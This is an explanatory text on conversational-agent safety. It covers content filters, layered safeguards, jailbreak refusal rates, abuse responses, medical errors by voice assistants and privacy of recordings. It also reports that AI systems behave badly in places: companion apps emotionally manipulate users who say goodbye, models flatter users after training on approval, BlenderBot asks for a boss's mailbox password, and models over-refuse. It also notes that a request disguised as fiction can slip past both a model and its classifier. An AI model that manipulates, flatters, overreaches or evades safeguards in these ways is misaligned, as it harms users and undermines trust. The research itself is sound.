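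The team added three kinds of exception to the filter. They read recorded conversations and listed harmless phrases that it had blocked, such as "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food". They trained a model to recognise factual questions, which the filter then let through. They made the program treat the names of people, films and other works as single units, so that the "Bond" in "James Bond" no longer matched the blocked word.

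Each exception has a weakness. The list of harmless phrases grows only after the filter has annoyed a user by flagging one. The rule for names works only when the program recognises the name, and in one test the program recognised just 63 percent of film titles. The exception for factual questions is the riskiest, because a wrong answer to a question like "How much ibuprofen can a toddler have?" could injure a child. This exception makes sense for a bot that mostly talks about films and sport, but would be a poor choice for one that parents might ask about medicines.

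### How current operators combine safeguards

Current operators use several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and later detection of misuse. Written rules come first, because developers have to decide what counts as harmful before they can train a system to avoid it.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how outside experts test its usage policy by giving the model difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, one such test found that Claude might sometimes give outdated voting information. Anthropic added a banner that sent people to an authoritative website, a simple way to keep the agent from presenting itself as an expert. But written rules cover only problems that someone has anticipated, as Microsoft found with Tay.

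Training lets a model apply the rules to wording that isn't on any list. OpenAI tests this training without the surrounding classifiers, because those could hide a model's weaknesses. Some tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. On a deliberately hard set of jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

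Training can also make a model too cautious. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score if it were tested only on harmful requests. OpenAI therefore measures refusals of legitimate requests alongside safe handling of harmful ones, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on both.

Classifiers check the conversation separately from the model that writes the replies. Anthropic runs several at once, each to detect a particular type of harm. When one detects a problem, the system can steer Claude's reply by adding instructions or, in a few cases, stop the reply. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or a closed account.

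Anthropic trains some of these classifiers from written rules. Developers list what is allowed, such as help with college chemistry, and what is not, such as help with making chemical weapons, and a model generates training examples from the rules. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. This result is for deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show how well a similar classifier would detect a mildly cruel joke made to a lonely teenager.

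Classifiers can also be unfair. Dinan and colleagues cite evidence that common training sets associate African American English and words for minority groups with toxicity. A classifier trained on such data could block some people's harmless messages more often than others'. An operator can check for this by comparing how often the classifier blocks harmless messages from different groups.

Adding a second safety layer helps less when both layers tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a classifier, tested separately, catches 90 percent of harmful replies. If their errors were independent, the classifier would miss only one of the model's ten harmful replies. But a request disguised as a scene in a novel may fool both, and if the classifier catches only half of the ten replies, five get through. Operators therefore need to test the layers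 together as well as separately.

Some harm becomes visible only over many messages. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. It also uses a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from different conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and looks for patterns across an account. These methods can catch harm that a single-message filter would miss, but they require the operator to keep or process more personal information. For minors in New York, they may also conflict with the coming ban on using personal information from earlier sessions.

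### Replying to insults and sexual harassment

Users can be offensive too, and the agent still has to reply. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) found abuse in about 5 percent of 600,000 conversations, most of it sexually explicit. Earlier studies had reported 11 to 30 percent.

The researchers wrote 109 typical abusive messages, sent them to commercial assistants, older scripted bots and trained chat models, and collected 2,441 replies. They then had 472 people rate how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace, from 0 to 1. Polite refusal scored highest, at 0.48. Flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, both at 0.34, and most other types of reply fell in a narrow range between. Yet Alexa refused politely only 2 percent of the time and Microsoft's Cortana 17 percent. One model trained on data without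 abusive words sounded flirtatious in 44 percent of its replies.

Jokes scored 0.31 with raters aged 45 and over, and between 0.43 and 0.45 with younger groups. They also scored higher after a question about the bot's gender than after a sexual comment. The analysis by age included only 190 raters, but an agent that can't tell who is speaking has good reason to avoid joking about harassment. Basu and colleagues, however, had CASPR tell one of 272 children's jokes after several offensive remarks in a row, to ease the tension.

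These ratings came from onlookers, who can judge whether a reply is appropriate but not whether it stops the abuse. *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020) tested with 98 participants how agents' replies to insults, threats and swearing affected emotions that tend to reduce aggression, such as guilt. But people who abuse an agent because a researcher asked them to may not react like people who chose to do it.

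Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, avoided this problem by testing replies on real users of their Alexa Prize bot. Over three months in 2020, they collected 13,276 conversations in which the user said something offensive. The bot used one type of reply throughout each conversation, and the researchers recorded whether the user offended again.

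| Type of reply | Example | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a reason | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Avoid the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Object and change the subject | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then a question about music | 47% |
| Avoid and change the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that", then a question about music | 47% |
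| Sympathise and change the subject | "Sorry to disappoint", then a question about music | 43% |
| Avoid, use the user's name and change the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter", then a question about music | 41% |

Changing the subject roughly halved the rate of repeated abuse, probably because a new question gives the user something else to answer, while asking "Why did you say that?" prompts more abuse. The other differences are much less certain. The advantage of sympathy was small and might not be significant under a stricter statistical test. The bot could use names only with users who had given them, and those users may behave better anyway.

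Li and colleagues worry that a bot that cheerfully moves on to music after an offensive remark could reinforce the stereotype UNESCO warned about, since Alexa had a female voice by default and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. But in their data, objecting to a remark before changing the subject worked about as well as politely avoiding it, so an agent can say that a remark is unacceptable and still get the benefit of a new topic.

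Many current agents also have a task to finish. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary requests, such as help with code or writing, while a scripted user became steadily more abusive over five messages. Each model went through 48 of these conversations in English and Chinese. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended half of its conversations without offering a way to resume, and GPT-5.6 Sol had ended 31 percent this way. Four other models never ended a conversation this way.

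Models that stayed in the conversation did not always help with the task, however. Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 final replies and objected to the abuse in 47, but did some work on the task in only seven. Grok 4.5 did some work in 44. The study didn't measure the quality of that work or whether any response would have calmed a real person.

For a homework helper, the second pattern seems better, because a pupil who swears at Pip over a hard equation still needs to solve it. Pip could object to the insult and return to the homework by saying, "Please don't call me that. Let's look at line two, where the minus sign disappeared." If the insults continue, Pip could pause and say how to resume or reach a tutor.

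### One sentence, four checks

Suppose a pupil types, "I'm going to shoot my sister tonight. Any tips?" In one conversation, the pupil's previous message was "My media homework is a one-minute film." In another, it was "She read my diary and I hate her." The table shows how four possible checks might handle this message. The classifier's score is invented.

| Check | What it examines | After the film message | After the diary message |
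|---|---|---|---|
| Word list that includes "shoot" | Individual words | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Classifier that blocks scores above 0.5 | The latest message | Scores it 0.7 and blocks it | Scores it 0.7 and blocks it |
| Language model | The whole conversation | Gives tips on light and sound | Asks what the pupil means |
| Classifier on the draft reply | The reply and the conversation | Lets it through | Lets it through |

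CASPR's exceptions wouldn't help here, because the sentence contains no film title and "Any tips?" asks for advice, not a fact. Raising the classifier's limit to 0.8 would allow the message about the film project, but also the possible threat. In this example, only the checks that use the earlier messages can tell the two cases apart. If the first two checks can block messages on their own, though, the language model never answers the ones they block. The company could instead have those checks send doubtful messages to the model with a warning attached.

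An angry pupil may also have a film to make, so the language model can be wrong too. It therefore responds to the diary message with a question instead of an accusation. If the pupil confirms a threat, a person needs to take over. A pupil could lie about the film, but would then get only advice about lighting. Lying is more dangerous when the same answer serves both a harmless and a harmful purpose. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous might be a careful parent or might intend to hurt somebody, and a person who intends harm could get the number by telling a false story.

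## Handling speech and private information

The four checks on the pupil's remark about shooting all started with the correct words, but a voice assistant first has to work out what was said. In many assistants, one program transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads the reply aloud. Newer systems use a single model that takes in and produces sound.

A small transcription error can affect every later step. *MedAstra* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about hypotension (low blood pressure) but whose words are transcribed as "hypertension" (high blood pressure). The assistant may then give an accurate answer about the wrong condition. Noise can also add words to a transcript. In an example from *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests software for writing up medical consultations, a patient mentions an aching ankle, and the noisy transcript adds a question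 about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug).

People who use a smart speaker with no screen can't see a transcript of their words, as they could if they typed, or any sources for the answer. The device usually reads out one answer, so listeners have to ask again if they want to compare it with another.

### Medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) tested how this could affect people's health. They gave 54 adults written problems about medicines and emergencies. Participants questioned each assistant in their own words and then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

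Participants settled on an action in only 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of these, the action could have caused harm, and in 27 it could have been fatal. The exchange about OxyContin and the ten o'clock alarm comes from this experiment.

| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 136 | 129 | 129 |
| Tasks that led to an action | 11 | 57 | 100 |
| Potentially harmful actions | 2 | 20 | 27 |
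| Harmful share of actions | 18% | 35% | 27% |
| Median trust, out of 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Alexa did little harm mainly because it rarely gave a usable answer. Siri led to the most harmful actions because people got answers from it most often, although a larger share of Google Assistant's answers did harm. People also trusted Siri most. It ran on a tablet, and they liked seeing a transcript of their question and choosing between web links. These features increased trust in Siri, but people still made 27 potentially harmful decisions using it.

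In 24 of the 44 harmful cases analysed in detail, the person began with a complete and correct question. One participant told Siri that a man had held his chest and fallen down. Siri searched the web for "I saw a guy Watertown in old is Jensen found out". The participant then asked what to do "if a guy falls down", without mentioning his chest, and ended up with first aid for a fall and no plan to call an ambulance.

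The experiment used invented problems and ratings that assumed the worst, so it can't show how often people came to harm. It also excluded non-native English speakers, the people most at risk of being misunderstood, because a pilot had found extremely high error rates for them.

An assistant can reveal a misunderstanding by repeating the question. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tried this with 32 people and four simulated assistants, all of which gave harmful advice about medicines. Before the advice, participants heard their question repeated either accurately or with errors, such as "a bad smell" for "asthma". They said they would follow the advice in 33 of 64 cases after an accurate repetition and 21 of 64 after a garbled one. Though only marginally significant, the difference suggests that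 repetition exposes recognition errors but also makes bad advice more convincing when the assistant gets the question right.

A spoken disclaimer had a clearer effect. After hearing that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice, people said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases, compared with 4 of 64 without the disclaimer. General warnings did little in Jones and colleagues' experiments, so this one may have worked because it came straight after the advice and mentioned a doctor. Several participants said they would stop listening if they heard the disclaimer every time.

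### Voice assistants built on language models

Language models have largely fixed the most obvious fault of older assistants, which was failing to answer. *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* describes a February 2023 test in which researchers asked four older assistants eight questions each about CPR. Only 4 of the 32 answers gave spoken instructions, and 9 suggested calling emergency services. ChatGPT, which they tested by text, gave relevant information every time.

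Better answers don't guarantee better decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who had help from a language model did no better than a control group using more traditional tools. The models' answers depended heavily on details such as whether someone said a headache had started "suddenly". The models tested are now old. The participants typed, but people can leave out such a detail just as easily when they speak.

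In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three newer voice assistants on 20 false claims, with three prompts per claim. Gemini Live repeated a falsehood in 14 of 60 answers, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Amazon's Alexa+ in none. On health claims, Gemini Live repeated a falsehood in one of 15 answers and the others in none. Some prompts asked for a fake radio report, so the results are better evidence of how well the assistants resist misuse than of how well they would help a confused patient.

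Voice agents have also become much better at completing tasks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. They completed 31 to 51 percent with clear American speech and 26 to 38 percent with noise, interruptions and varied accents, while a text model completed 85 percent. On a revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now lists Phonic 1.1 at 83 percent and Gemini 4 Live at 75 percent. The gain probably isn't due to an easier test, because GPT-Realtime-1.5, which *τ-Voice* also tested, scores 39 percent on the revised version.

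An agent with a good average score can still perform poorly for some users. In the original study, accents reduced the xAI agent's clear-speech score by 38 percent but barely affected Google's. An operator therefore needs separate results for each accent its customers are likely to have.

Models can also give different advice when the same facts are presented as speech instead of text. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) gave six models 170 medical cases. GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery in 26.5 percent of cases presented as text and 5.3 percent of the same cases presented as speech. One small Qwen model recommended it in 97.6 percent of cases when given the original text and 14.8 percent when given transcripts with an average of about six errors per hundred words. The gap between text and speech narrowed for most models when they had to name a likely disease first. All six models are old,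 but an operator can easily copy the method by putting identical questions to its agent by voice and by text, then investigating any that get different answers.

A system that processes audio could use the speaker's tone, which a transcript leaves out. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, found that four commercial systems mostly ignored tone. When playing an emergency dispatcher, every system ended the call in each of its five attempts, although the person was crying while insisting that nothing was wrong. When playing a bank officer, the systems approved a frightened caller's $8,400 transfer in 19 of 20 attempts. Yet three of the four could identify the distress or fear when the researchers asked about it directly.

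When told to consider tone as well as words, the systems stopped many of the transfers requested in a frightened voice but kept only one of 20 emergency calls open. The voices were synthetic and the attempts were few, but the results were very consistent. Operators shouldn't assume that an agent will act on distress just because its model can detect it.

Speech has advantages too, especially for people who find reading or typing difficult. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* describes an agent that phoned patients in their own language about bowel-cancer screening. Among Spanish speakers, 18.2 percent opted for a test, compared with 7.1 percent of English speakers. The result is encouraging, though it doesn't show whether a human caller would have done better.

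### Accidental activation and shared devices

A smart speaker listens constantly for its wake word, such as "Alexa". A small program on the device checks the last few seconds of sound, and the speaker starts sending a recording to the operator only when the program finds a match. Similar sounds can also trigger a recording. In 2018 an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the device had mistaken pieces of background talk for its wake word, a request to send a message, a contact's name and a confirmation.

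Dubois and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television near smart speakers and observed rates as high as 1.43 false activations per 10,000 words. At that rate, a home with 20,000 words of talk and television a day would have about three false activations daily, or roughly 1,000 a year. A stricter detector would reduce false activations but miss more real requests. A switch that disconnects the microphone lets people prevent false activations, and a light or tone at the start of each recording helps them notice any that occur.

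During a conversation, agents can also respond to speech that isn't meant for them. In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated calls, the customer told someone else, "Give me a moment", and the agent answered, "Sure, take your time."

On a shared speaker, anyone in the room may hear a private reminder or ask for someone else's messages. Voice profiles can help distinguish household members, but they require the operator to create a biometric record, and guests won't have a profile. Asking a model how old the speaker sounds is a poor way to recognise children. When Bartelds and colleagues played GPT Realtime 2 recordings of older adults reading lines written for a young child, it never guessed an adult age in 40 attempts. It is safer to send private answers to the user's phone and require a code for purchases.

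### Why people tell machines private things

Some people feel close to their voice assistants. Seymour and Van Kleek (2021), in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants*, surveyed 500 owners in the UK. Among the 328 with Alexa, people who felt closer to it tended to trust it more (correlation 0.58), as did people who saw it as more human-like (0.31). People who saw it as more human-like also tended to feel closer to it (0.40). How long people had owned the device made no detectable difference.

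The survey can't show whether closeness produces trust or the reverse. Trust in Amazon correlated with both, at about 0.5, so people's view of the company may explain part of the link. Seymour and Van Kleek warn that companies dependent on personal data have a reason to make assistants more sociable.

Experiments suggest two reasons why people confide in machines: less fear of disclosure, and reciprocity. In a 2014 study by Lucas and colleagues, people who believed a virtual interviewer was automated reported less fear of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than people who believed a human was controlling it. This fits Campos-Castillo's point that a chatbot won't judge teenagers or spread their secrets at school. Moon found in 2000 that people revealed more to a computer that first gave information about itself.

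The sense of safety can be mistaken. A chatbot doesn't gossip, but its operator may store the conversation and let employees read it.

### The harms users name

Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo (2024), in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI*, had 13 volunteers discuss a personal topic with Meta's BlenderBot and OpenAI's ChatGPT for 15 minutes each. From the conversations and later interviews, they identified nine harms: monitoring, intrusive questioning, combining scattered facts into a profile, linking facts to reveal something new, identifying the person, disclosure to others, weak security, manipulation, and secondary use (using data for a purpose the person didn't expect).

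When one participant wanted help asking for a raise, BlenderBot promised to keep the secret, then asked for an email address and password so it could get into the boss's mailbox. The participant later worried that it might call the boss. Another participant was happy to discuss going back to school but would not have given an address or social security number. Withholding those details helps prevent identity theft but doesn't protect the contents of an intimate conversation.

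Participants feared most of these harms but had not experienced them, and a sample of 13 is too small to show how common such fears are. The list is still useful because the harms need different remedies; encryption, for example, doesn't help someone who objects to the questions.

### The recording cases

In 2019, news organisations reported that contractors for Amazon, Apple and Google were listening to samples of users' recordings to improve speech recognition. An anonymous whistleblower at an Apple contractor told *The Guardian* that reviewers regularly heard medical discussions and couples having sex. The Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 Google recordings and found 153 that the assistant should never have made. Legal cases over recordings followed.

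| Company | Payment | Conduct at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $25 million civil penalty, 2023 | Keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default, and failing to delete all transcripts when parents asked |
| Apple | $95 million class-action settlement, 2025 | Recording people after accidental Siri activations and disclosing conversations to third parties |
| Google | $68 million class-action settlement, 2026 | Recording people after accidental Google Assistant activations and using conversations for advertising |

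All three companies denied breaking the law and settled before any trial could test the claims. The payments were small for companies of this size. Apple's equalled about nine hours of its profit, and its users could claim at most $20 per device. The Amazon case, which the US government brought under a children's privacy law, is the most useful to designers because it did not depend on accidental activation. A written copy of what a child had said could remain after a parent pressed "delete".

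### What to keep and for how long

The surest way to protect private speech is not to collect it. A smart speaker can set a timer without sending a recording anywhere, but harder questions usually need a larger model on the operator's computers. In March 2025, as it prepared to launch Alexa+, Amazon withdrew an option that had let some Echo owners avoid sending their recordings to the company.

Memory across conversations saves users from repeating themselves, but it creates the kind of profile that Gumusel and colleagues' participants feared. On a shared device, memory may reveal one person's questions to another. Users should be able to see, correct and delete what the agent remembers, and to have a conversation that it won't remember. California's and New York's new laws restrict memory further for minors.

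Human reviewers can catch errors that software misses, such as a wrongly transcribed medicine. They don't need the user's name, but removing it may not be enough to protect privacy, because people say names and addresses aloud. Asking permission reduces the number of recordings and may leave out the users whose speech the system handles worst. That is a real drawback, but paying volunteers with a range of accents to record test questions is a better solution than reviewing everyone's recordings without asking.

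Deleting a conversation doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already been trained on it. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking Claude's consumer users whether it could train on their chats, which it would keep for five years if they agreed and 30 days if they didn't. A choice like this is meaningful only if the default and the wording don't push people towards agreeing.

Courts can also override a promise to delete, so an accurate deletion notice mentions legal orders. In May 2025 a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. The duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

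### A data table for a kitchen speaker

Suppose a company sells older couples a kitchen speaker that answers questions, keeps a shopping list and gives medicine reminders. The periods below are design choices, not legal requirements.

| Data | Why the speaker needs it | Kept for | Who can see or hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound before the wake word | To detect the wake word | Three seconds, on the device | Nobody |
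| Recording of a request | To produce a transcript | Until the reply ends | Nobody, unless the user donates it |
| Recording from a false activation | No use | Deleted on detection | Nobody |
| Transcript and reply | To handle follow-up questions and complaints | Seven days | The speaker's owner; support staff if the owner asks for help |
| Medicine schedule | To give reminders | Until the user changes or deletes it | The user and one relative the user chooses |
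| Voice profile | To tell the couple apart | Until the user deletes it, on the device | Nobody |
| Shopping list | To add and read out items | Until someone deletes it | Everyone in the home |
| Donated recordings | To find recognition errors | 90 days | Trained reviewers, without the account name |

The seven-day limit on keeping transcripts is the hardest choice. If a user complains about a wrong answer two weeks later, the company can't check what the speaker said. Keeping every transcript for a year would solve this, but it would also create a detailed record of the couple's health and habits. A button that saves a single conversation along with the user's complaint about it is a reasonable compromise.

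The owner's access to transcripts is a problem too, because one partner could read the other's questions. The company could show each person only the requests that match their voice profile and leave unmatched requests out of the history.

When a user sets a medicine reminder, the smart speaker repeats the medicine and dose and waits for a yes. When the reminder is due, the speaker says only "You have a reminder" and sends the details to the user's phone, because visitors might overhear. Before launch, engineers can test deletion by asking the speaker about an invented word, deleting the request, and searching the recordings, transcripts, support files and backups for any remaining copy.

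## Avoiding manipulation and unhealthy dependence

A smart speaker's transcripts might show that one of its owners talks to it most on Sunday evenings, when nobody else is home. The speaker could then suggest calling a friend, or it could try to prolong the conversation. Deleting transcripts after a week limits what an operator can learn about people's habits, but an agent can still exploit someone's loneliness within a single conversation.

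### A test for manipulation

Persuasion gives people reasons that they can examine and reject. Manipulation deceives them or exploits a weakness, such as guilt or fear of being alone. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to distinguish the two. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, writing about online services in 2019, defined manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decisions. That definition covers a disguised advertisement, but not a chatbot that openly begs a user to stay. Robert Noggle's 1996 account covers both. In his view, a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers out of place, such as guilt when the person has done nothing wrong.

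Noggle's account also explains why an emotional message can be fair. Someone who is about to drive home drunk ought to be afraid, so frightening them with a true message about car crashes isn't manipulative. But his definition depends on what the manipulator thinks, and a reviewer can't determine that from a chatbot's transcript, so they have to judge the message itself.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, define manipulation for one situation, the moment when a user says goodbye. They look for a reply that appeals to a specific emotion, comes after the user has clearly signalled an intention to leave, and tries to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. A reviewer can extend this idea to other messages in three steps:

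1. Note what the user had decided or asked for just before the message.
2. Cross out every reason in the message that is true and relevant to the user's own interests.
3. Fail the message if what remains still pushes the user away from that decision, or towards something the user didn't ask for.

The table applies the test to five messages. In the first four, the user has just said good night.

| Agent's message | What still pushes the user | Result |
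|---|---|---|
| "Good night. Your shopping list is saved." | Nothing | Pass |
| "Before you go, your essay hasn't saved yet." (This is true.) | Nothing | Pass |
| "Before you go, there's something I've never told you." | Curiosity about a secret | Fail |
| "I'll be so lonely without you." | Guilt about leaving | Fail |
| "Stopping those tablets suddenly can be dangerous. Please ring your pharmacist first." (This is true.) | Nothing | Pass |

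A conversation can mislead someone even if every message in it passes review. For example, an agent may say nothing false but offer only evidence for what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that such one-sided evidence can lead even an ideally rational person towards beliefs far from the truth. Reviewers should therefore also check whether the agent left out anything a fair adviser would have mentioned. Two people should mark each transcript separately, because some cases will be close.

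### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early web chatbot, and in about 12 percent of conversations with two newer companions. The share passed 50 percent among people who had exchanged many messages. An app can therefore treat a farewell as a sign that a user, often a heavily engaged one, is about to leave.

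De Freitas and colleagues tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish to see what apps do with this information. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand.

They judged 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, along with 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.AI's and 13.5 percent of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's main figure of 37.4 percent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the rate to 31 percent.

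Three experiments then tested how these replies affect people. In the first, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

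| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to be hurt by being left | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 70 |
| Press for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 60 |
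| Hint at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restrain the user | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignore the goodbye | Carries on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | | 0.2 | 46 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The hint worked best, keeping them for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. The paper reports up to 14 times as much engagement, a ratio that is large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing.

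The hint made people curious, while the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent the user was polite about it. After repeated pleas, one participant reassured the chatbot and told it to take care of itself.

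In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. An app therefore doesn't need a long relationship with someone for this tactic to work.

Customers may not punish a company for using the hint either. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them significantly more likely to quit the app, warn others or think the company deserved to be sued. Clinging and restraint made all three significantly more likely. A company that responds only to complaints would probably drop those two cruder tactics and keep the hint, which is the most effective.

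These experiments don't show how hearing such replies every night for a year affects someone. The researchers paid the participants, told them when to say goodbye and gave them a companion they had never met. In three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of the arm-grabbing may have been role-play that regular users expect. The audit also can't show whether anyone designed the replies, because a language model can pick up such lines from fiction or from training that rewards long conversations. An operator can still run the same audit on its own app in a few days.

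### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers often train a language model on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to score replies, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly. If raters like being agreed with, replies that agree with them get higher scores.

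Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two replies are equally useful but one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 55 percent of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, the flattering reply then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In the ideal case, training changes the odds of flattery as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(score difference/β),

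where β sets how strongly the developers hold the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common choice, a model that used to flatter in half of such cases will do so in 88 percent. With β at 0.05, it will do so in 98 percent. Real training is messier than this, but the calculation shows how a bias that raters would hardly notice in themselves can become a habit in the model. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues confirmed that replies matching a user's views were more likely to win real comparisons.

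Developers who train chatbots on ratings of single conversations overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

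On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it too flattering. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

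*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from 11 models with human advice. The models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which someone left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

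Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical version of a chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering version felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In experiments with imagined conflicts, telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't reduce the effect, and neither did a neutral, machine-like style, so developers can't solve the problem just by changing the chatbot's tone.

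In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 American adults spent three weeks either discussing personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or using no chatbot. At the end, those with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version, though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference seems to come from comparing people with the chatbot, since those with the flattering version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people they knew.

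The effect is small, and the researchers chose topics where flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They also used GPT-4o, now an old model. But even a small effect could matter across hundreds of millions of users, and people don't seem to avoid flattering chatbots. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three versions unlabeled, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, but they more often said it understood them best.

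Some users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) complained that praise from ChatGPT meant nothing once they realised it would praise anything. Others valued the constant support, and some compared it to therapists' methods. But a reply can comfort someone without endorsing what they did. For example, "That sounds like a horrible argument" is kind and leaves room to ask how the other person saw it.

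### Political persuasion

Chatbots can also change political opinions, mostly by making factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27 percent. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, while tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

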